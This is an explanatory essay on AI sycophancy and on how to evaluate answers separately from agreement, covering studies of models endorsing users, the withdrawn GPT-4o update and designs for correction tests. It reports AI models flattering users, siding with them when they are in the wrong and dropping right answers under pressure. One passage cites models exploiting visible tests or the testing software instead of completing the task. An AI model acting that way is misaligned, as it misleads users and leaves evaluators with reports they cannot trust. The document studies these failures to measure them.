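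Agreement can also make people more confident in themselves without making them rely on the AI. In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (2022), Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues asked 493 people to predict whether criminal defendants would be rearrested. On ten hard cases, the researchers switched between two equally accurate models so that the prediction on screen matched the participant's 1, 5 or 9 times. Among participants who never learned the outcomes, those with 5 matches rated their confidence in their own predictions 0.38 points higher on a five-point scale than those with 1 match. Participants who learned the outcomes showed no such effect.

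The extra confidence was hard to justify, since participants were right on only 45 percent of the hard cases. Agreement had little effect on how much they relied on the model, unlike in Lu and Yin's first experiment. This may be because Fogliato and colleagues varied agreement on cases where people were unsure, while Lu and Yin varied it on cases where people were confident. Fogliato and colleagues also told participants beforehand that the model's probabilities were well calibrated. And because they divided the sample among 18 conditions, they could easily have missed a small effect.

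### What the "49% more often" figure means

These experiments used simple predictions. People also ask chatbots whether they were right to shout at a sister or ignore a friend's messages, and an AI can please them by taking their side. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how often 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Llama, took the user's side.

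Their main result is that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often" than people did. The figure appears to be in percentage points. It matches the average of three tests:

| Test | People who endorsed the action | Models, on average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for advice | 39% | 87% | 48 points |
| 2,000 forum posts judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% | 51 points |
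| 6,560 statements about harmful actions | No figure | 47% | 47 points |

A percentage increase from 0 percent is undefined, so the second test can only contribute percentage points. The Decoder also reads the paper's chart for the first test in percentage points, with the models 38 to 55 points above the human rate. On those requests, the models endorsed the user's action over 120 percent more often than people did. The average also treats the human rate for harmful statements as zero, which is plausible for forging a supervisor's signature but less plausible for every statement in the set.

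The rates for advice and harmful statements leave out replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly disapproved of the action. For a typical model, the rates cover only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice and 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements. A 47 percent endorsement rate among those 1,432 statements is therefore about a tenth of the full set, which is still a lot of encouragement for bad ideas.

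### A forum's verdict as the standard

The second test uses the verdicts of r/AmITheAsshole as its standard. On this Reddit forum, people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one case that The Decoder mentions, the poster had left trash hanging from a park tree. Cheng and colleagues selected only posts where the community had decided against the poster, so the human endorsement rate is zero by construction.

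Because the test uses only posts on which the forum judged the poster to be in the wrong, mistakes in the verdicts can only make the models look worse. If the forum were wrong about one post in ten, a perfectly accurate model would side with the poster in 10 percent of cases, and the test would count those cases as sycophancy. A model that condemned every poster would get a perfect score, so a developer would also need posts on which the poster was in the right to find out whether a model can tell good behavior from bad.

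The Reddit voters are also a particular group with their own norms, and they can read one another's comments before deciding, so a large majority may contain far fewer independent judgments than votes. Cheng and colleagues got similar results with crowdworkers' judgments, which makes the result less likely to depend on something particular to Reddit, though the two groups may still share many assumptions about what people owe each other.

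The voters heard only the poster's side and still decided against them, which makes the verdicts more credible. Forum errors could explain the 51 percent rate only if the forum were wrong about roughly half of these posts, which is hard to believe. The test is therefore good evidence that the models sided with users too often, but weak evidence about any single post. In a case like the trash on the tree, a model's answer may be defensible even though it disagrees with the forum.

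### How taking someone's side affects them

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong but GPT-4o's response had supported the poster. They then read a reply that either endorsed their actions or agreed with the community. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of live chat with a model whose replies either endorsed or disapproved of their actions.

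The table shows the estimated effect of the endorsing reply compared with the disapproving one, in points on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Rating | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
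| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 percent of those who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received endorsement.

The imagined conflicts provide the best evidence about accuracy. Both groups read about the same events but received opposite verdicts, so at least one verdict was wrong, and people gave higher ratings to the one that contradicted the community. The live chats are weaker evidence because nobody knows who was at fault. Some participants may have felt more justified because they were in the right, and a model that disapproved of them would deserve its lower rating.

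The experiments also had no neutral group, so they can't show whether endorsement made people more certain, disapproval made them less certain, or both. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

A warmer tone didn't change how much the replies affected people's judgment of the conflict, so making a chatbot's language less gushing may not solve the problem. In the second experiment, participants who were told that the reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who were told it came from a person, but it swayed their view of the conflict just as much. A survey showing that users are skeptical of a chatbot is therefore poor evidence that they can resist its mistakes. Participants often described the endorsing models as "objective" or "fair", and those who considered the adviser more objective were more strongly affected.

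Hall and Hart (2026), summarized in Lee's (2026) Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, added an ordinary chatbot to the comparison. Each of the 438 participants discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their view, one that challenged it, or a popular model with its default settings. People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more willing to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer, more thoughtful replies. The default model's effects were close to those of the validating one.

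These users' answers to "Did you enjoy this?" would lead a developer to choose a different chatbot than their answers to "Did you learn anything?" Neither set of answers shows which chatbot gave better advice. Lee points out that the experiment covered a single conversation on one kind of topic and didn't measure whether anyone made a better decision. A challenging chatbot can also make people think hard about a mistaken objection.

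### The GPT-4o update

Before OpenAI released its GPT-4o update in April 2025, it had other favorable signs besides the approval of trial users. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, adds that OpenAI's other tests before the release missed the model's sycophancy, and that the company had asked its testers to focus on tone and style without telling them to look for sycophancy. Some testers still noticed that the model seemed slightly off.

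The new reward for thumbs-up ratings favored pleasing answers and also weakened the influence of older rewards that had kept sycophancy in check. Within days of the release, users complained that the model flattered them and supported harmful ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update.

Those complaints were also user feedback, and they were right, but they differed from the trial results. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A thumbs-up rates one answer. Someone told that their business idea is brilliant may be pleased, but after hearing the same about their next nine ideas, they will probably start to doubt the praise. A short trial that collects ratings of single answers can miss a pattern that annoys people after a week.

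The update was also easy to catch because the flattery was obvious. Users can't complain about errors they don't notice, so a model whose answers matched their false beliefs without obvious flattery might have kept its good ratings for much longer.

OpenAI first promised to change its training methods and its instructions to the model, and to add safeguards for honesty. Its longer account in May dealt with testing. According to Franzen, the company would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a release. It also admitted that numbers alone are not always the best way to judge a model. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) describes the new principle as testing a model's behavior like any other safety risk.

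Letting testers' objections stop a release is a clear improvement. But if that rule had been in place in April, someone would still have had to decide that "slightly off" was enough reason to hold back a model that users liked. A measured rate of sycophancy would have been easier to act on than a vague impression.

### When the AI knows who is asking

Lee notes that OpenAI also thought ChatGPT's memory of its users might make sycophancy worse. A chatbot with a profile of a user can infer their opinion even if they don't state it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the effect of such profiles on 14 models, using 3,298 messages written for invented users. Each message contained a claim that the model might wrongly endorse. The models answered each message once without a profile and once after a one-paragraph profile of its invented user.

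The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points, from roughly 22 to 29 percent. The rate rose for all 14 models, but only by 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini, a small model from 2024. The average is therefore a poor guide to the effect on any particular chatbot.

The extra text alone didn't cause the increase, since a profile of a different user had little effect. A long conversation about math, science and coding lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.45 points. Long conversations that revealed a user's personality and opinions raised it by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when they came from a different user. The profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the message. The total increase was then 2.42 points after technical questions and 3.53 points after a conversation with the same user.

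The invented users' attitudes affected the models' responses more than the profiles did. Without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2 percent of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0 percent of messages from users who welcomed it. Higher stakes barely changed the effect of a profile.

The researchers wrote the messages to tempt a model into agreeing with that user, so ordinary conversations should contain far fewer such messages. Some of the increase may also be more reasonable than it looks. If a user makes a claim about their own life and the profile fits it, the model has slightly more reason to believe them, though a profile can't make a false factual claim true.

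A chatbot that developers test without user profiles may behave differently for the people who use it every day. Satisfaction ratings are unlikely to reveal the difference, since a chatbot that remembers its users may be both more helpful to them and more likely to agree with them. Users who want a second opinion can turn off the chatbot's memory and ask without revealing which answer they hope for.

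### When satisfaction is good evidence

Someone who asks how to stop a spreadsheet from turning product codes into dates will know within a minute whether the answer worked. If they rate the answer after trying it, their rating depends mostly on whether it was right, but before trying it they can only go by how it reads.

Suppose users approve of 80 percent of right answers. They also approve of 70 percent of wrong answers before trying them, but only 10 percent afterward.

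| | Rated at once | Rated after trying |
|---|---|---|
| Approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by | 1.1 | 8 |
| Approval rate if the AI is 80% accurate | 78% | 66% |
| Approval rate if the AI is 90% accurate | 79% | 73% |

When users rate the AI immediately, halving its errors raises approval by only one point, so a slightly friendlier tone could easily make a less accurate model look better. When they rate it after use, the same improvement raises approval by seven points. Overall approval is lower with these later ratings, which a company may not like, but they are a much better measure of accuracy.

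Quick feedback can also make people more careful. Ars Technica's *“Cognitive surrender” leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* (2026) describes experiments in which participants could consult an AI that sometimes gave faulty answers. Small payments and immediate feedback for correct answers made participants 19 percentage points more likely to overrule a faulty one. Because the experiment combined the two incentives, it doesn't show how much feedback alone would have helped. A 30-second time limit reduced successful corrections by 12 percentage points. Across all the experiments, people accepted faulty reasoning 73.2 percent of the time and overruled it 19.7 percent of the time.

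Users can't always tell from the result whether an answer was right. Most colds go away within a couple of weeks, so a user who takes a useless remedy on a chatbot's advice will probably get better and may thank the chatbot. A program can run without an error message and still calculate the wrong tax. Satisfaction is good evidence of accuracy only if a wrong answer would usually have led to a visibly worse result.

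Some users for whom the answer failed will leave without rating it, so the remaining ratings will look too good. The developer can reduce this bias by choosing a random sample of conversations and asking those users a few days later whether the answer worked, which is a better question than whether they liked it. Following up with people who don't reply reduces the bias further.

Satisfaction can't show whether some advice was right, however long afterward people are asked. In a 2026 South Korean survey cited by Lee, 17.8 percent of the 449 people who had recently used AI for mental health or counseling said they had made a major decision on its advice, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, newspapers were freest to please their readers when the truth came out late or never, and a chatbot that gives this kind of advice is in a similar position.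 Someone who leaves their partner will never learn how the relationship would have gone, so still being happy with the advice a year later doesn't show that it was right.

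## How to test correctness separately from agreement

Evaluators can compare many of an AI's answers with the facts instead of with people's opinions, though they can't do this with advice to leave a partner. The tests below start with the most convincing, which tend to be slow or to work for only some questions.

### Outcomes that arrive later

If an AI predicts which borrowers will repay a loan, the developer can record the predictions and later compare them with who repaid. What raters or users believed at the time doesn't affect the score. Similarly, biopsies and follow-up can settle what a scan showed.

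The main drawback is the delay. A company that releases a new model every few months may replace a model before it gets the results.

Outcomes can also be missing for the cases that matter most. Suppose an AI reads 1,000 scans, 50 of which show cancer. It flags 60 scans, and biopsies confirm cancer in 40 of them. The developer learns about the 20 false alarms but not about the 10 cancers the AI missed, because doctors don't usually do biopsies on patients whose scans look normal. To find those 10, someone has to follow up all 940 of the other patients, because a random sample of 100 of them would include only about one of the missed cancers.

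The AI's answer may also change the outcome. If doctors treat a patient because an AI predicted a heart attack, the treatment may prevent the attack, and a correct prediction will look wrong.

### Mechanical checks

A computer can check some answers immediately, and a confident tone doesn't affect the result. A proof checker accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones.

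A proof checker doesn't check whether the formal statement means what the user intended. Suppose the user wants a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the formal version mistakenly has "odd numbers" instead of "primes". The checker will accept a trivial proof of that version, so a person who understands the question still has to read the statement.

Unit tests can miss bugs that affect few inputs. If a bug affects 5 percent of inputs, 20 randomly chosen tests will miss it 36 percent of the time, and 60 will miss it 5 percent of the time.

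An AI that can see the tests may write code that passes them without solving the problem. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, cites a report by the evaluation group METR on advanced models that exploited visible tests or the testing software instead of completing the task. Developers should keep some tests hidden and read the code of any model that does much better on the visible ones.

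### Planted items

When no program can check the work, a developer can mix in items with known answers. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) used 200 engineering problems about trusses, the frameworks of bars that support many bridges and roofs. The researchers solved each problem by two independent methods and had a person review it. They then generated student solutions, planted one mistake in some of them, and had 13 models check whether the work was correct. The models detected the mistake and identified the step containing it in 90 to 100 percent of cases.

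The researchers also tested whether the models rejected good work. They showed the models correct solutions while the student insisted the solutions were wrong, citing friends, a professor and an answer key. On problems each model had solved itself, Gemini 4 Argon rejected 1.6 percent of the correct solutions and GLM-5.3-Flash rejected 50 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.5 percent of the problems, the second-highest share, but confirmed only 78 percent of the correct solutions.

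The student's insistence may not have caused all of these rejections, because the researchers never asked about the correct solutions in neutral words. Running the benchmark cost about $2,000 in fees, which discouraged them from adding more versions.

Developers can also test human evaluators with planted errors. If an evaluator approves 6 of 20 outputs that contain a planted error, they miss about 30 percent of such errors, with a margin of error of about 20 points. Combined with the evaluator's results on correct outputs, this gives an estimate of the evaluator's accuracy, which is needed in the formula for calculating the AI's accuracy from agreement.

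Planted errors are often easier to find than real ones. The truss solutions were neatly typed, had numbered steps and contained at most one mistake, so Apostolakis and colleagues treat the detection rates as an upper bound. Known answers can also leak into a model's training data, and tests can become too easy. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), recent models gave no sycophantic responses in 22 of 24 comparisons on older sycophancy tests. The paper concludes that the tests were too easy for these models, not that the prompting method it studied had failed. Each comparison used only about 30 responses, so a model with a true sycophancy rate of 10 percent could occasionally have scored zero.

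### Changing the user's stated view

The next test measures how much a user's opinion affects the AI's accuracy. The developer asks the AI each question in two separate conversations, one where the user's message includes the right answer and one where it includes a wrong answer. Over many questions, any difference in accuracy beyond chance comes from the answer the user gave.

Suppose the AI copies the user with probability 0.5, as in the earlier copying model, and otherwise answers independently with 90 percent accuracy. When the user states the right answer, the AI is right whenever it copies and 90 percent of the time when it doesn't, so its accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 95 percent. When the user states a wrong answer, the AI can be right only if it doesn't copy, so its accuracy is 0.5 × 0.9 = 45 percent.

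The 50-point gap is the copying rate. Since the AI answers independently on the other half of the questions, dividing 0.45 by 0.5 recovers its 90 percent accuracy. If R is the AI's accuracy when the user is right and W its accuracy when the user is wrong, then

c = R − W

b = W / (1 − c)

where c is the copying rate and b is the AI's accuracy when it answers independently. A single agreement rate couldn't separate the two.

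The formulas assume that the AI copies right and wrong suggestions equally often and that a suggestion has no effect when the AI doesn't copy it. They also assume that the AI copies as often on questions it would get right as on those it would get wrong, which is often false. Suppose an AI knows the answers to 80 of 100 yes/no questions and never copies on those, but always copies on the 20 where it would otherwise guess. It gets all 100 right when the user's suggestions are right and 80 right when they are wrong. The formulas give the correct copying rate, 20 percent, but put the AI's independent accuracy at 100 percent instead of 90.

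Asking each question a third time, with no stated view, reveals the problem, because this AI would score 90 percent, not the estimated 100 percent. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses all three versions to test models trained on arithmetic conversations in which the user's answer was always right. These models learn to confirm users' answers in general, including wrong ones, and a test in which the user was always right would have missed this.

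*PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) asked 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions, both neutrally and with a false claim from a supposed expert added. The added claim reduced the accuracy of GPT-4, the oldest OpenAI model tested, from 72 percent to 18 percent, which implies a copying rate of 75 percent. GPT-5 chose the expert's wrong answer only 4 percent of the time.

### Giving up right answers and wrong ones

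Users also challenge answers that an AI has already given. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) asked three 2024 models questions about mathematics and medicine, then disputed their answers. The rebuttals ranged from a simple contradiction to an argument with citations. The paper calls a change from a right answer to a wrong one "regressive" sycophancy and the reverse "progressive" sycophancy.

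In SycEval, 14.66 percent of 15,345 responses changed from a right answer to a wrong one (regressive), and 43.52 percent changed from wrong to right (progressive). The study's overall sycophancy rate of 58 percent combines the two, although three-quarters of the changes made the answer right. In *FIGS*, a benchmark based on longer conversations, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) criticize SycEval for treating justified changes as sycophancy.

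These percentages also depend on how often the first answer was right. Suppose a model gives up 20 percent of its right answers under pressure and corrects 50 percent of its wrong ones. If 90 percent of its first answers are right, 18 percent of all responses are regressive and 5 percent are progressive. If only 40 percent are right, the figures are 8 and 30 percent, although the model reacts to pressure in the same way. Developers should therefore report the share of right answers given up and the share of wrong answers corrected.

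Yang and colleagues tested three open models with SycEval, and the finished versions gave up right answers in 43 to 68 percent of cases. All three models are small, so these figures are weak evidence of how the largest current models behave.

*Room to Reconsider* (Ook Lee, 2026) found that the result also depends on how much the model can write before it settles on a final answer. Lee responded to several small models' answers, right or wrong, with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B on exam questions, with length measured in tokens (words or parts of words).

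| Longest reply allowed | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |

Chance could explain the small loss with short replies, but not the gain with long ones. If g is the share of right answers given up and f the share of wrong answers corrected, accuracy changes by

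(1 − b)f − bg

so a challenge raises accuracy when b is below f / (f + g). For the longer replies, this threshold is 76 percent, and Qwen3-4B started at 66 percent. A model with the same rates that started at 90 percent would lose about 8 points, because it has more right answers to give up. The formula assumes that users challenge right and wrong answers equally often. If users mostly challenge wrong answers, the effect will be better.

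A model can apologize without changing its answer. Models apologized in 33 percent of the responses that Alnasser and colleagues collected, and in 59 percent of those apologies they kept the original claim. Testers should record the tone and the final answer separately.

### When changing an answer is reasonable

A user's opinion can be evidence, so an AI that changes its answer when a user disagrees may be reasoning well. Suppose an AI is 90 percent sure of its answer to a yes/no question, and an independent user who is right 80 percent of the time disagrees. The AI's odds of being right fall from 9:1 to 2.25:1, or 69 percent. It should be less confident but keep its answer. If it had started at 60 percent, its chance of being right would fall to 27 percent, and it should switch.

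Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, tried to separate this kind of reasoning from sycophancy. They asked models to estimate the probability of an outcome, such as how a negotiation would end, when nobody had given an opinion, when a named third party had predicted the outcome, and when the user had predicted it. If the opinion matters only as evidence, it should have about the same effect whether it comes from the user or the third party.

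With one way of asking for probabilities, all six models in the published comparison moved further toward the user's opinion than toward the third party's. The average extra shift was equivalent to moving from 50 to 52 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 50 to 76 percent for Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. About four-fifths of GPT-4o mini's shift toward the user's opinion also appeared when the opinion came from the third party.

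The researchers also checked whether the user's opinion made the models' estimates less consistent with Bayes' rule. Suppose a model gives an outcome a 40 percent chance and considers a new piece of evidence three times as likely if the outcome will happen as if it won't. Its estimate should then rise to 67 percent. If its estimate is instead 75 percent, and 85 percent once the user predicts the outcome, the user's opinion has increased the error. If its estimate had been 55 percent and the user's opinion had raised it to 65 percent, the error would have shrunk. The researchers found that agreeing with the user tended to increase the error of models that had overreacted to the evidence and to reduce the error of those that had underreacted.

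This test needs no answer key, but it measures consistency rather than truth. The Bayesian answer also leaves out the user's opinion, so a model that gives that opinion reasonable weight may appear to make an error. A user's opinion may also deserve more weight than a stranger's, for example on a question about the user's own family.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested newer models on exam questions, where the user has no such advantage. False claims from an apparently credible source influenced the models more than false claims from the user. The user's claims had about the same effect when only a private grader would see the answer. The researchers conclude that the models give unsupported claims too much weight as evidence, rather than agreeing mainly to win the user's approval. But the models followed users more often than neutral third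 parties, as in the study by Atwell and colleagues.

### Models that resist too much

Training a model to resist its users can teach it to reject corrections that are right. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested this on 1,000 questions that models had answered incorrectly. The user then suggested the right answer but added that they weren't sure. Models fine-tuned on examples of resisting sycophancy accepted 27 to 47 percent of these corrections, while models trained with the paper's own method accepted 65 to 80 percent. Because the user expressed doubt, not every rejection was a clear mistake.

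In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) pressured models that had answered correctly to change their answers. They gave models that had answered incorrectly a better reason to change, a reference note. On one set of factual claims, training Llama 3.1 8B to resist pressure made it 33 percentage points less likely to give up a right answer, but also 54 points less likely to correct a wrong one after reading the note. Training it both to resist pressure and to correct errors solved the problem in this case, but the same approach failed to improve both in 7 of 16 combinations of model and dataset.

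A model may get a low sycophancy score because it rarely changes its answer, even when the user is right. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78 percent. When the suggestion came from a credible source, the figures were 27 and 98 percent. Half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong, so Opus 5 must have rejected many correct ones.

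To measure this, a developer should include valid and invalid corrections and report how often the model accepts each. Sinha (2026), in *SycoBench-600*, calls the ability to tell them apart "correction selectivity" and found that a model's willingness to change its answer doesn't guarantee it. Which model is better can depend on how often its users are right, as in this invented example:

| | Accepts valid corrections | Accepts invalid corrections | Responds correctly if 90% of corrections are valid | Responds correctly if 50% are valid |
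|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 60% | 76% | 60% |
| Model B | 40% | 5% | 45.5% | 67.5% |

The developer should also vary the evidence behind each correction. Pulipaka and colleagues give the example of a team lead who suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. A model should keep saying that this is unproven if the user merely insists, but change its view if the user produces a verified message in which the colleague admits it.

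### When there is no answer key

A developer can measure copying on a yes/no question without knowing the answer. The AI gets the question twice, once with the user saying yes and once with the user saying no. An AI that ignores the user gives the same answer both times, so it matches the user's view 50 percent of the time, while an AI that always copies matches it 100 percent of the time. If m is the overall share of matches and the AI copies both views equally often, the copying rate is 2m − 1. In the earlier example, the AI matches 95 percent of right suggestions and 55 percent of wrong ones, or 75 percent overall, which again gives a copying rate of 50 percent.

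This also works for matters of taste. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) found that Llama 3 8B agreed 90 percent of the time with a user who said that books are better than movies. It disagreed about as often with a user who said the reverse, so it had a stable preference and wasn't just being sycophantic. On seven other topics, including cats versus dogs, it agreed with both sides, 93 percent of the time on average. However, a low copying rate doesn't show that the answers are right, because a model can repeat the same mistake whatever the user says.

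The psychologist Dražen Prelec and two colleagues proposed a way to find the right answer even when most people are wrong. As *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) describes it, each person answers the question and also predicts how others will answer. The method picks the answer that is more common than people predicted. The usual example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people tend to say yes, but the capital is Harrisburg.

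Suppose 80 percent say yes and 20 percent say no. Those who say yes expect 90 percent of people to say yes. Those who say no realize that the mistake is common and expect 84 percent to say yes. The average prediction is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 84, or about 89 percent. Only 80 percent said yes, so "no" is surprisingly popular, and the rule correctly picks it.

To see why this can work, suppose 95 percent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 80 percent would say yes if it weren't. People who are unsure which is true will predict a share between 80 and 95 percent. The actual share will then be above the average prediction if the answer is yes and below it if the answer is no.

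The rule fails if the people who know the answer don't realize how common the mistake is. If those who said no had expected only 30 percent to say yes, the average prediction would have been 78 percent, and the rule would have picked "yes". It also fails if everyone has the same misconception. With 100 people, the 80 percent figure has a margin of error of about 8 points, so chance could easily hide a smaller difference between the votes and the predictions. As *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) points out, the original rule assumes that people answer honestly. Predictions become hard to collect when there are many possible answers.

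A developer could use the rule to choose which items to investigate. If the majority approves an AI's answer but rejection is surprisingly popular, some raters may have noticed a mistake that the others missed.

### What a validation report should state

Someone who reads that an AI "agreed with human experts 90 percent of the time" can't tell what the figure is worth without knowing how the developer obtained it. A validation report should state:

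- Who judged the outputs, what they knew about the subject, and how many people judged each item. If a language model did some of the judging, the report should name it.
- What the judges saw before they answered. If they gave a judgment before seeing the AI's answer and then revised it, the report should include both versions.
- How accurate the judges were on items with known answers, with separate figures for correct and incorrect items and the number of each.
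- How accurate the AI was when the user's claim was true, when it was false and when the user made no claim. As with preference labels, an overall figure can hide poor results on false claims.
- Which items the people and the AI disagreed on, who turned out to be right, and what evidence settled each case. The report should list unresolved cases separately and give the results of checking a random sample of the agreements.
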